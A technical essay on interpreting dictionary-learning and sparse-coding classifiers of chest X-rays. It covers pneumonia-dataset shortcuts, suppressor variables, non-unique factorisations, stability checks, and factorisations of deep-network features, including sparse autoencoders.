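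In the two-region example, the coefficients compare the brightness of the lungs with that of their surroundings, which a radiologist might approve of. This comparison would also be less sensitive to differences in exposure. An image that is slightly paler all over has more of both atoms, but their coefficients have opposite signs, so the increases partly offset each other.

### Why a patch of pneumonia is hard to represent

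Each atom assigns a fixed brightness to every pixel in the picture, which suits a feature that appears in the same place in every child. The location of pneumonia often varies from child to child. In the sample images that Lee and colleagues reprint from Kermany and colleagues, bacterial pneumonia appears as a dense patch, called a consolidation, in one lobe, and viral pneumonia appears as a more diffuse pattern across both lungs.

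If an atom covers ten zones of the lungs evenly, its best-fitting coefficient measures their average brightness. A consolidation that raises the brightness of any one zone by 1 increases the coefficient by 0.1, and so does a faint haze that raises all ten zones by 0.1. The coefficient therefore can't be used to distinguish a dense patch from a slight general paleness.

An atom for a single zone would work better in that zone but be useless in the other nine. Covering patches of every position, size and shape would take many such atoms, but the program has only 25, which must also represent the ribs, hearts, shoulders and arms of several thousand children. An atom for one kind of patch in one place would help reconstruct few images, so it would barely reduce the reconstruction error. Deep networks that slide small filters across the image avoid this problem because the same filter can respond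 to a patch anywhere.

Lung-wide atoms should therefore suit viral pneumonia better than bacterial pneumonia. But *Analyzing inter-reader variability affecting deep ensemble learning for COVID-19 detection* counts 2,780 bacterial and 1,493 viral images in the collection, so about two thirds of the pneumonia cases are bacterial, the kind these atoms represent poorly. A large consolidation would still raise the average brightness, but a small one might not raise it enough. Comparing the error rates for the two kinds would have tested this, but the paper reports no such comparison.

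### Tests the experiment left out

The team interpreted the atoms from its own inspection, and no radiologist rated them. A radiologist's rating would have been useful, but it would have measured only whether the atoms look medically sensible.

Removing atoms would have been more informative, and easy with a model that trains in two minutes. One could set the three large coefficients to zero and score the 624 test images again. If accuracy fell to near 62.5%, the model would depend on those atoms. If accuracy hardly changed, the classification would depend on the other 22, whose small coefficients can still add up to a large effect when the amounts are large. Deleting the three atoms and fitting the codes again would also make sense, because the remaining atoms might compensate for the loss.

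The X-ray results also appear to come from a single fit. Lee and colleagues averaged five runs for the handwritten digits and the job advertisements, but they report no repeat runs for the X-rays. Different starting values can lead to different atoms, so it is unclear whether a second run would again produce two bright atoms and one dark one.

The team also didn't test the model on images from a second hospital. *NeuroPlast* reports that a different model trained on the Guangzhou images had an accuracy of 97.9% on that collection and 79.5% on normal and viral pneumonia images from a database compiled in Qatar and Bangladesh. On the second set, it correctly classified 99.4% of the pneumonia cases but only 59.4% of the normal images. Its AUROC was still 0.949, so it ranked most patients correctly but scored the new normal images too high. The 99.4% may be too high, because public COVID-19 collections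 have often reused Guangzhou images, and some of these cases may have been in the model's training data. A classifier based on average lung brightness would be prone to similar false alarms wherever normal images are paler, although the *NeuroPlast* result doesn't show that brightness was the cause.

### Exposure, framing and positioning

Several features of the images other than disease, including exposure, could have produced the same three atoms. *Binary Classification of Pneumonia in Chest X-Ray Images* notes that the Guangzhou collection includes underexposed and overexposed images. A uniform shift in brightness would partly cancel out, as explained above, but a loss of contrast would not. If lower contrast raises the brightness of the lungs from 0.3 to 0.35 and lowers that of the surroundings from 0.6 to 0.55, the image contains more of the bright-lung atom and less of the dark-lung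 atom, and both changes move the score towards pneumonia. If the sicker children's images had lower contrast for some technical reason, the model would have learned to use that difference.

Framing could matter because the dark-lung atom depends on the rest of the picture. A tighter or looser frame changes how much pale shoulder and abdomen appears, and how much black background. The original files also vary in shape and size. *Comparative analysis of supervised and self-supervised learning* reports a range of 384 to 2,916 pixels along one side and 127 to 2,713 along the other. In the version used there, each image was cropped to a square before it was shrunk. Lee and colleagues mention only resizing. If they didn't crop, the lungs in a picture 1,500 pixels wide and 1,000 high would have become a third too narrow for their height, and the pixels would partly reflect the shape of the original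 file.

That possibility deserves attention because of a reader's comment on SciProfiles (2022) about another pneumonia classifier built on this collection. The reader wrote that image sizes are "completely different between normal and pneumonia cases" and that this information seems to leak into other features of the images. The comment includes no figures, but it is the closest thing to a documented shortcut in the Guangzhou data. A simple check would be to train a classifier on only the width and height of each file. If that classifier did much better than chance, every accuracy figure for the collection would be in doubt, including the deep network's 92.8%.

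Positioning is a third possibility. If a toddler twists or breathes out at the wrong moment, the lungs appear in a different shape and place, and a model tied to fixed pixels will get ribs or abdomen where other images show lung. *Accurate Recognition of Pneumonia and COVID-19 by Geometric Shape Normalization* (2026) describes a way to reduce this problem by warping every pair of lungs to a common outline. A classifier reached 98.60% on the warped images, 96.24% on images with the borders cropped off, and 99.26% on the original images, where labels and other traces outside the lungs may have helped. Warping would help a dictionary of whole-image atoms more directly, since the same pixel would then show roughly the same anatomy in every child.

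In *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients*, Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues (2021) looked for such cues in three other collections. They separated the lungs from the background and compared the grey levels of 1,000 pneumonia cases and 1,000 controls from each collection. In two collections, the background alone partly separated the cases from the controls. In the third, CheXpert, they saw no evident difference. They also proposed training a classifier while erasing more and more of the lungs. If the background contains no such cues, the classifier's AUROC should fall to 0.5.

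*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests one cue at a time, using detectors for properties such as sharpness or contrast. If such a detector can separate sick patients from healthy ones, a classifier could use that cue as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were both shortcuts in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Medical curators also removed unreadable scans from the Guangzhou images, but the test would still be needed to show whether those images contain the same shortcuts.

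### Other factorisations of chest X-rays

Other researchers have factorised chest X-rays, mostly checking whether the result classifies well. In *Approximating sparse semi-nonnegative matrix factorization for X-Ray covid-19 Image Classification*, Sekma, Mhamdi and Naanaa used 576 COVID-19 images and 1,583 normal ones, each reduced to 180 by 150 pixels. Their method, which uses no labels, allows negative entries in the atoms but not in the codes. It learns one atom per class and assigns each image to the atom it most resembles. It grouped 93.88% of the images correctly, compared with 92.96% for NMF and 92.08% for k-means, a standard method that groups similar images. They do not describe what the atoms look like.

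Three methods with no access to the diagnosis all recovered it surprisingly well. They can only find the largest differences between images, and early signs of lung disease are seldom among those. There were 1,583 normal images, exactly the number of healthy children in the Guangzhou collection. If these are the same images, the methods may have separated small children from adults, or one hospital's equipment from everyone else's. *Classification of COVID-19 on chest X-Ray images using Deep Learning model* (2021) warns about this problem in studies that combine the children's images with COVID-19 images. It also describes an experiment in which Maguolo and colleagues blacked out the lungs, trained a COVID-19 classifier on what was left and got similar results. In *Batch x-ray*, Maleki, Ovens and colleagues deliberately created the problem to study how it misleads a classifier, pairing the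 Guangzhou pneumonia cases with normal images from a different source. Lee and colleagues avoided it because both of their classes came from the same hospital and age group.

*Tiled sparse coding in eigenspaces for the COVID-19 diagnosis* (2021) addresses the difficulty with patches more directly. Because signs of pneumonia usually occupy small regions, the method cuts each radiograph into small tiles and learns its dictionary from them. A consolidation can then fill most of a tile instead of a small part of a whole-image atom. But the atoms come from PCA, so they are harder to read as parts of a chest.

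Erdogan and Demirtas (2025), in *SVD Based Least Squares for X-Ray Pneumonia Classification Using Deep Features*, also used the Guangzhou images but factorised the output of a pretrained deep network instead of the pixels. Their best model reached 90.28% on the harder task of telling normal, bacterial and viral images apart. A network they trained from scratch scored 97.51% on its training images but only 81.20% on the test images, so a good fit to this collection's training set is weak evidence of accuracy on new images. They write that the linear form of their classifier "enhances interpretability", but they report no test of this, and its inputs are network features that no radiologist could name.

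## What a coefficient on an atom does and does not tell

Lee and colleagues read the sign of each pneumonia coefficient as showing which class its atom goes with, and the size as the strength of the association. This reading has a sound starting point, because the score really is a sum with one term per atom:

$$a = b + \sum_{j=1}^{r}\beta_j v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the atom's value for the image, which is $h_j$ in a feature-based model and $w_j^{T}x$ in a filter-based one. The constant and the atoms' terms add up to exactly the model's score for the X-ray, so Rudin's argument that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere doesn't apply.

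An atom adds its coefficient times its value, $\beta_j v_j$, to an image's score. Suppose atom A has a coefficient of 0.05 and a value of 40, while atom B has a coefficient of 0.5 and a value of 1. A adds 2 to the score and B adds 0.5, although B's coefficient is ten times as large.

Even the contribution can be misleading, because it can be large without helping to separate sick children from healthy ones. If every child's X-ray contains about 40 units of A, the atom adds about 2 to every score, which doesn't distinguish between them. An atom's usefulness for telling patients apart depends on how much its value varies. If A's value has a standard deviation of 1 and B's has one of 2, a typical difference between two children changes the score by about 0.05 through A and about 1 through B. For a single patient, it therefore makes sense to report $\beta_j(v_j-\bar v_j)$, where $\bar v_j$ is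 the atom's average value. These terms are also exact, and add up to the difference between the patient's score and the average score.

### Size depends on scale

In a feature-based model, one can double the brightness of an atom, halve the amount of it in every code and double its coefficient. The rebuilt images and the scores stay the same. The same holds for any positive number $c$:

$$w_j \to c\,w_j,\qquad h_j \to h_j/c,\qquad \beta_j \to c\,\beta_j$$

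In a filter-based model, the coefficient has to change the other way. Doubling the atom doubles its product with the image, so the coefficient must halve to compensate. In both kinds of model, comparing the sizes of two coefficients requires knowing the scale of both atoms.

In most of their experiments, Lee and colleagues required the squared entries of the dictionary to add up to at most 1. All the atoms share this limit, so one can be much brighter than another. A brighter atom needs smaller coefficients in the codes to contribute the same amount to the images, which lowers the L1 penalty. Without any limit on the atoms, the program could keep shrinking the penalty by brightening them all, without making the codes any sparser. With the shared limit, it can reduce the penalty by giving more brightness to the atoms that the images use most.

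Let $S_j$ be the total use of atom $j$ when all atoms have length one, where length is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If the program gives the atom length $c_j$, the penalty is proportional to $\sum_j S_j/c_j$. Under the limit $\sum_j c_j^2\le 1$, the penalty is smallest when the lengths are proportional to $S_j^{1/3}$. An atom that the images use eight times as much is therefore twice as long, and its coefficient in a feature-based model is twice what it would be if the atoms had equal lengths. A tenfold difference in length would require a thousandfold difference in use, so differences in length are unlikely to explain the whole lead of the three large pneumonia coefficients. But this calculation assumes that training reached the best scaling, and the 100 rounds that Lee and colleagues ran may not have been enough.

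Multiplying each coefficient by the standard deviation of its atom's value gives a number that doesn't depend on the scale factor $c$, because rescaling an atom changes the coefficient and the standard deviation by inverse factors. This product is the change in score for a typical difference between patients in that atom's value. Scaling every atom to length one before reading the coefficients also removes the dependence on $c$, but it doesn't show which atoms' values vary between patients.

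### One template, many sets of coefficients

A two-class filter-based model amounts to a logistic regression on the pixels. Its pixel weights, $t=W\beta$, form a single image, the template. The atoms affect the score only through the template, and many combinations of atoms and coefficients produce the same one. Here are two, for images of three pixels:

$$2\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\0\end{pmatrix}+1\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\3\\1\end{pmatrix}=2\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\1\end{pmatrix}-1\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

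The second atom is the same picture in both versions, but its coefficient changes from 1 to −1 without changing any prediction. The image $(1,3,2)$, for example, scores 13 either way, but the second atom contributes 5 to that score in the first version and −5 in the second. Two doctors who each saw a different version of the same classifier would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the atom counts towards pneumonia or against it.

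Reconstruction may not show which dictionary to prefer. The image $(1,3,2)$ is one unit of $(1,1,0)$ plus two of $(0,1,1)$, and also one unit of $(1,2,1)$ plus one of $(0,1,1)$. If every training image contains at least as much of the atom $(0,1,1)$ as of $(1,1,0)$, both dictionaries rebuild the training set perfectly without negative amounts.

Adding the atom $(0,1,1)$ to any image raises the score by $3+1=4$ in both versions, even where its coefficient is −1, because the extra brightness also increases the image's overlap with the other atom. A filter-based coefficient gives the effect of increasing an image's overlap with one atom while keeping its overlap with every other atom fixed. In the second version, that requires darkening some pixels while brightening others, which is an odd change to make to an X-ray. A more useful number to print beside each atom is $t^{T}w_j$, the change in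 score from adding that atom to an image.

Feature-based coefficients are more robust in this respect. If the original coefficients are 2 and 1, the same change of dictionary turns them into 3 and 1, so the atom that kept its picture also kept its coefficient. This holds whenever reconstructions are exact and no atom is a mixture of the others, because the coefficient is then the score, apart from the constant, that the model gives to the atom's own picture. The contributions still change because the codes change. For the image $(1,3,2)$, the second atom contributes 2 with the original dictionary and 1 with the new one.

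The same freedom exists with 25 atoms. Multiplying the atoms $W$ by any invertible matrix $Q$ and the codes $H$ by its inverse leaves the reconstruction unchanged, since $(WQ)(Q^{-1}H)=WH$. Forbidding negative entries rules out some choices of $Q$, but often not all of them.

Collecting more X-rays doesn't necessarily help either. Lee and colleagues also studied a non-negative filter-based model, assuming that a true set of atoms and coefficients generated the data. Their bound on the distance between the truth and a nearby solution has one part that shrinks as the number of images grows and another that is proportional to a penalty on large values. They can't let that penalty shrink to zero, because without it the data may not distinguish the true values from others nearby.

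### When the atoms are unique

Under some conditions, plain NMF allows only one set of atoms, apart from their order and scale. *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (Donoho and Stodden, 2003) explains such conditions geometrically. If each image is a point with one axis per pixel, the non-negative mixtures of the atoms fill a cone. The cone must contain every image and stay inside the region where no pixel is negative. When the images spread out far enough across the faces of that region, only one cone fits.

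Donoho and Stodden give examples of artificial image collections that meet their conditions. In these collections, each part has pixels of its own (separated support) and the parts appear in all combinations (factorial sampling). Chest X-rays are far from factorial sampling. Every image shows ribs, a heart and a diaphragm together, so little in the data stops a program from merging half a heart with some ribs.

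Later work relaxed the conditions. The strictest one, separability, requires that for each atom at least one image consist of that atom alone. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) credits Huang and colleagues with a weaker requirement, that the codes be "sufficiently scattered". With three atoms, for example, images that mix each pair in proportions of 3 to 1 and 1 to 3 are enough, but images that only mix each pair equally are not. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) states the theorem that an exact factorisation is unique if the codes and the atoms are both sufficiently scattered and the number of atoms equals the rank of the data. For the atoms, the condition applies to pixels instead of images, so separability would mean that each atom has a lit pixel that is dark in all the others.

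The review *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) explains that the scattered points have to touch every face of the non-negative region. Each atom must therefore be unused in some images and completely dark at some pixels, which is easy to check on a fitted dictionary. In the three-pixel example, a single training image of $(1,1,0)$ would have ruled out the second dictionary, which can't rebuild that image without a negative coefficient.

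According to *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022), the codes and the atoms are unlikely to both meet the condition in practice. The codes typically do, because they contain many zeros, but the atoms often don't, for example in imaging. An L1 penalty on the codes therefore helps mainly with the table that already tends to meet the condition. The atoms of a whole chest are harder because they overlap nearly everywhere.

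Non-uniqueness has partial remedies. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) studies conditions under which some atoms are unique even though the whole dictionary isn't. Minimum-volume NMF selects the atoms that enclose the data most tightly, and *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) analyses it under a graded family of conditions that has separability as a special case. But the uniqueness theorem is about plain, exact NMF, whereas twenty-five atoms rebuild a chest X-ray only roughly, and a supervised model adds a label term that the theorem doesn't cover.

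### Coefficients on values that carry no signal

Even if the atoms are unique and the scales are equal, a large coefficient can belong to an atom whose value is unrelated to the disease.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) show in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a linear model can give a measurement with no signal as large a weight as one with signal. In their example, one measurement of brain activity is signal plus noise, $x_1=s+d$, and the other is the noise alone, $x_2=d$. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are 1 and −1.

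The same thing could happen in an X-ray. Let $s$ be the haze that pneumonia adds to the lungs, $d$ the exposure of the image, $x_1$ the brightness of the lungs and $x_2$ the brightness of the shoulders. A sick child with a haze of 2 and an exposure of 5 has $(x_1,x_2)=(7,5)$. A healthy child whose image has an exposure of 7 has $(7,7)$. Their lungs look equally bright, so the classifier can separate them only by using the shoulders. The shoulders get a weight of −1, even though bright shoulders are not a sign of health. The pneumonia model's atom with the negative coefficient, which is dark over the lungs, may work this way.

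Statisticians call a variable like $x_2$ a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a model may need to give age a weight to correct for that change. The paper also lists lighting and objects that hide part of the scene as possible suppressors in photographs. Body size could be a suppressor in X-rays of children aged one to five.

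The weight on a suppressor can be positive, and it can exceed the weight on the real signal. Haufe and colleagues construct a case where two classes differ only in the first of two channels, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, and the second has 0.04. The best linear combination reaches 0.92 and gives the second channel twice the weight of the first.

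Their correction is to ask a different question of the data. A classifier's weights form a filter, which extracts the signal from the measurements. To see where the signal appears, one needs the pattern, which shows how strongly each measurement varies with the classifier's score $\hat s$:

$$p_j=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_j,\hat s)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat s)}$$

In the exposure example, the score is the haze. If haze and exposure are independent, the pattern is 1 for the lungs and 0 for the shoulders. In the case with correlated noise, the weights are in the ratio 1 to 2, but the pattern is proportional to $(1,0)$. Brain researchers now use the correction, for example in *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* and *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings*. For a classifier of chest X-rays, computing the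 pattern for each atom's value takes one pass through the images. One can also compute the pattern for each pixel and display it as a picture, which stays the same if the atoms change but the scores don't.

### Which of the two numbers is faithful?

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that such examples refute the widespread view, which it attributes to Rudin among others, that linear models are easy to interpret. Explanation methods designed for more complex models have the same problem. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues calculated how a range of methods treat one informative feature and one suppressor. In one of their settings, the noise in the two features has a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, and their formula gives the suppressor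 a weight −1.01 times that of the informative feature.

Most of the methods gave the suppressor some importance. These methods included setting a feature's weight to zero, shuffling its values between cases, and the popular attribution methods SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients. Haufe's pattern gave it exactly zero importance, as did three other methods that also account for how the features vary together.

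In images, neighbouring pixels can become suppressors for each other. *EXACT* (2024) describes benchmarks in which a small T or L shape distinguishes the classes and a smoothing step spreads the background noise across nearby pixels. A pixel outside the shape then contains information about the noise inside the shape, and explanation methods tend to mark such pixels as important. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) is about reducing these errors in non-linear models.

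Whether they are errors depends on the purpose. Wilming and colleagues call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the true label, so by their definition a suppressor should get zero. But the classifier does rely on it. In the exposure example, blacking out the shoulders would make the scores badly wrong. The weight of −1 is therefore faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, and an importance of zero would not be.

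The pattern can fail in the opposite way. Suppose a third measurement is an exact copy of the haze, and the classifier gives it a weight of zero because the other two already supply the haze. Its pattern is 1, as high as that of the lungs, although changing it would not change any score. A metal letter that the model does not use could likewise appear in the pattern because it happens to be common among sick patients. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* adds that the pattern is a covariance with the model's prediction, not with the true outcome, so a poor model's pattern may have little to do with the disease.

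An engineer can use the coefficients to find out what could disrupt the classifier, such as a new exposure setting. The pattern shows what high-scoring X-rays have in common, but doctors shown a coefficient next to a picture of an atom will probably think the coefficient shows this.

The choice of atoms can create or remove a suppressor. The lung and shoulder values $(s+d,\,d)$ are a mixture of a haze atom $(1,0)$ and an exposure atom $(1,1)$, in the amounts $s$ and $d$. A feature-based model with these atoms needs coefficients of 1 and 0 to recover $s$, since the code has separated the haze from the exposure. A filter-based model with the same atoms gets the products $s+d$ and $s+2d$, so it needs coefficients of 2 and −1. The single-region atoms $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ rebuild the same images just as well, but with them the feature-based model needs coefficients of 1 and −1. A coefficient of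 −1 on an atom may therefore depend on which of two equally good dictionaries training produced.

### Correlated atoms and repeated fits

When two atoms have nearly equal values, the regression can split the weight between them in many ways. If their contribution to the score should be three times their common value, coefficients of 3 and 0, 1.5 and 1.5, or 5 and −2 all give almost the same predictions. This probably applies to the two nearly identical atoms that plain NMF learned from the handwritten digits.

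Filter-based models are especially prone to this problem on X-rays. A brighter image has a larger product with every non-negative atom, so the atoms' values tend to rise and fall together. In an ordinary linear regression with two inputs, a correlation of $\rho$ between them makes the standard error of each coefficient $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. This factor is about 3.2 at a correlation of 0.95 and about 7 at 0.99. Logistic regression behaves similarly.

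With a large dictionary, the same image can also have several codes, even after training has fixed the atoms. This is possible because, as Gangeh, Farahat and colleagues (2015) note in *Supervised Dictionary Learning and Sparse Representation*, atoms needn't be orthogonal and can even be linearly dependent, meaning that one is a mixture of others. An L1 penalty favours the code whose coefficients have the smallest total absolute value, but where two codes are nearly tied, a small change in the image can change which atom gets the credit.

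Good accuracy doesn't rule out any of these problems. On the job advertisements, the accuracy of Lee and colleagues' filter-based model had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points over five runs. The predictions were therefore about equally good each time, but the groups of words and their coefficients may have differed.

To find out, one can repeat the fit and compare the atoms:

1. Train the model many times on the same images from different random starting values. This shows how much the result depends on the start.
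2. Train it again on resampled data, drawing children at random with replacement and keeping all of a child's images together. This shows how much the result depends on which children happened to be in the collection.
3. Scale every atom to length one, and adjust its coefficient to match.
4. Pair the atoms of each new dictionary with those of a reference dictionary so that the total similarity is as high as possible. A common measure of similarity is the cosine, which for atoms of length one is the sum of their pixel-by-pixel products.
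5. For each reference atom, report how often it has a close match, along with the range of its coefficients and the share that have the same sign.

The threshold for a close match needs care because non-negative pictures of the same body region overlap a great deal, so even unrelated atoms can have a high cosine. In the three-pixel example, $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,2,1)$ have a cosine of 0.87, and the other atom is unchanged while its coefficient changes sign. Comparing the matches with the similarity between different atoms of the same dictionary indicates roughly how much similarity overlap alone would produce.

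Suppose that, over 50 fits, one atom has a close match in 48 and its coefficient is always between 0.9 and 1.3. A second atom has a match in 45, but its coefficient ranges from −0.8 to 1.1. An engineer could reasonably write that the first atom counts towards pneumonia in this kind of model, but she could write only that most dictionaries contain the second.

Reporting only an average would hide the difference between these atoms. *Frame-invariant topological representations of trabecular bone microarchitecture for strength prediction* (2025), a study of bone scans, scaled the Haufe patterns from its repeated fits to equal length and averaged them into a consensus. That is a sensible way to get one picture, but readers also need to see how much the fits disagreed. For a filter-based model, the templates are worth comparing too. If the templates agree across fits while the atoms and coefficients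 don't, the classifier is stable and only its division into atoms is arbitrary.

### Association and cause

A coefficient describes how the score depends on an atom's value, but not why that value is high in a particular X-ray. An atom that brightens the lungs has the same coefficient whether its value is high because of fluid or because of exposure, framing or positioning.

It also doesn't say why the atom helps to predict the label. Wilming and colleagues distinguish suppressors from confounders, which affect both another feature and the label and so create misleading associations. They mention watermarks in photographs as an example. A confounder differs from a suppressor in that it does vary with the label, so a model can use it as a shortcut. Putting the coefficient and the pattern side by side helps to identify suppressors, but not confounders:

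| Coefficient, adjusted for scale | Pattern | What the atom may be |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | A sign of the disease, or a shortcut |
| Large | Near zero | A suppressor, such as exposure |
| Near zero | Large | Something that accompanies the model's evidence but that the model doesn't use |
| Near zero | Near zero | Mostly a means of rebuilding the image |

The first row matters most for safety, and neither number can separate the cases within it. An atom showing a referral centre's metal letter could have a large coefficient and a large pattern, just like an atom showing fluid. A person can tell them apart only if the letter is visible in the atom. If the shortcut is a slight difference in contrast between two wards, the atom may look like ordinary lung. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) covers a related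 question, which causal conclusions each kind of model can support in brain research.

### Checks that would support a reading

Someone might claim that a model gives a higher pneumonia score because an atom detects haze in the lungs. For that to be true, the atom's coefficient would need to keep its sign across repeated fits, and the atom's value would need to vary enough between children to affect their scores. Other checks would test the claim more directly.

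One test is to set the atom's coefficient to zero, as suggested above for the three pneumonia atoms, and then train a new model without the atom. If accuracy falls in the first step but recovers after retraining, the original model uses the atom, but the information is also available elsewhere and another fit might well get it from there.

Another test is to change the image rather than the code. An engineer could add realistic haze to the lungs in healthy X-rays, compute new codes and see whether the score rises mainly through this atom's term. She should then repeat the test with changes to the exposure, the framing and the brightness of the shoulders. If those changes move the atom's value as much as the haze does, it would be wrong to call the atom a haze detector, even if it looks like one. This test would also reveal an atom that is dark over the lungs and so gets its value from elsewhere.

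The medical name of the atom should be tested separately. Radiologists who don't know the coefficients could grade haze, exposure and positioning in a few hundred X-rays, and the engineer could check which grade best tracks the atom's value among children with the same diagnosis. This restriction matters because, in the full collection, anything that differs between sick and healthy children will track the atom to some extent.

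Finally, she could apply the same atoms and coefficients to images from a second hospital. If the atom's value still rises with haze there, but other factors, such as how the hospital exposes its images, no longer make it differ between sick and healthy patients, then the name was right but the coefficient doesn't transfer. If the value no longer follows the haze, the name was wrong or applied only to the first hospital's images.

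## Dictionaries fitted to the inside of deep networks

The classifier in the pneumonia experiment computed its score from the dictionary atoms. Researchers also fit dictionaries to deep networks that are already trained, such as a DenseNet. These dictionaries reconstruct the network's internal features instead of the pixels, and the network computes its score without them, so deleting one wouldn't change any predictions. Their atoms can therefore describe the network's features well without showing how the network uses those features.

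Suppose the last layer of a network has just two features. The first follows body size and has a variance of 100, and the second follows haze in the lungs and has a variance of 1. The score depends only on the second. A dictionary with the single atom $(1,0)$ captures 99% of the variance (100 out of 101), but if the network computes the score from the rebuilt features, every patient gets the same score.

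When the features feed straight into a final logistic regression, as in the DenseNet described earlier, simple arithmetic reveals this kind of failure. Let $f$ be the features, $w$ the network's own coefficients, $d_j$ the atoms, $h_j$ their amounts and $e$ the part of the features that the atoms fail to rebuild. Then

$$z = b + w^{T}f = b + \sum_j h_j\,(w^{T}d_j) + w^{T}e$$

Each atom's coefficient, $w^{T}d_j$, comes from the network, so no new regression is needed. The last term is the part of the score that the atoms leave unexplained. In the example, the atom's coefficient is zero and the last term contains everything that varies between patients. This formula doesn't work for features from earlier layers because the layers after them are not linear, so researchers have to change the features and see how the score changes.

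### Factorising feature maps

The most direct extension of the earlier methods is to apply NMF to a network's features. *Interpretability of Automatic Infectious Disease Classification Analysis with Concept Discovery* (Sizikova, Vendrow and colleagues, 2022) does this for a network trained to detect tuberculosis, using a method that Collins and colleagues published in 2018. The network, VGG-16, turns an X-ray into a 14 by 14 grid with 512 nonnegative feature values in each cell. Each cell becomes one column of the table $X$, so a single X-ray supplies 196 columns. NMF then computes a few atoms, each a fixed mixture of the 512 features, and the amount of each atom in every cell. Putting each atom's amounts back on the grid and enlarging the result gives one heat map per atom.

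Because the method treats every cell separately, the same atom can appear anywhere in the picture, unlike the whole-image atoms of the pneumonia model.

Sizikova and colleagues call their general framework NMFx. It includes a version that also uses labels:

$$\min_{W,B,H\ge 0}\;\lVert X-WH\rVert_F^2+\lambda\,\lVert Y-BH\rVert_F^2$$

The table $Y$ gives every cell the label of the whole image, so in a patient with tuberculosis even the cells over the shoulder are labelled tuberculosis. The matrix $B$ is a new classifier fitted to the codes, so the labels push the atoms to reflect the diagnosis rather than the network's score. The labels can even be ones the network never learned. This may help someone looking for signs of disease, but it makes the atoms a less direct description of the network.

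On TBX11K, a public collection of tuberculosis X-rays, the team shows three atoms. The first marks the upper lungs, where tuberculosis is most common. The second marks the lower lungs and the centre of the chest, which the disease sometimes affects, and the third marks areas outside the lungs. The maps covered larger and more consistently placed regions than maps from two other methods did.

Sizikova and colleagues suggest that such maps let clinicians see whether the tool is evaluating the areas they would look at themselves. But the factorisation contains no information about the network's score. An atom for the upper lungs will appear if the network's features differ between the upper and lower lungs, whether or not the score depends on that difference. The third atom deserves the most suspicion, because a network that had learned a shortcut might be using exactly the areas that the paper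 describes, correctly in medical terms, as not expected to help with diagnosis. The paper's evidence is visual, so it concerns plausibility. Removing each atom in turn and recomputing the score would have tested faithfulness.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single network feature often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has features by giving each concept its own direction in the feature space. The directions overlap, but they interfere little if only a few concepts occur in any one image. If this is correct, the dictionary should have many more atoms than the layer has features, with only a few active at a time.

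A sparse autoencoder tries to learn such a dictionary. It is a small network with two steps, an encoder that computes the code and a decoder that rebuilds the features:

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(Ef+c), \qquad \hat f = Wh+d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of $W$ are the atoms, and training adjusts the matrices $E$ and $W$ and the constants $c$ and $d$ to minimise the average over many images of

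$$\lVert f-\hat f\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j h_j$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the L1 penalty from the earlier dictionaries. The amounts in the code can't be negative, but the entries of an atom can be. The encoder also computes the code in one pass, whereas NMF requires a search.

A tiny example shows the mechanism. Suppose a layer has two features and represents a chest drain as $(1,0)$, fluid around the lung as $(0,1)$ and a pacemaker as $(1,1)$. The first feature then responds to both drains and pacemakers. A sparse autoencoder can separate the three concepts with

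$$E=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad c=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad d=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The features $(1,0)$ give the code $(1,0,0)$, where only the drain atom is active, and $(1,1)$ gives $(0,0,1)$, where only the pacemaker atom is active. However, an X-ray with both a drain and fluid would also have the features $(1,1)$, so its code would indicate a pacemaker instead. The penalty is lower for this code because it uses one unit of one atom rather than one unit each of two. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of features, so different findings should produce identical features less often, but the sparsest description of an image can still be wrong.

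The penalty also makes the amounts too small. If an atom of length one should appear in an amount of 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.2, the total loss is lowest at an amount of 0.9. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) measured this effect by keeping the same atoms active and refitting only their amounts. The amounts rose by 22.5% on average, and the reconstruction error fell by 91.2%. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest amounts, a rule called TopK. With TopK, refitting lowered the average amount by only 0.05%.

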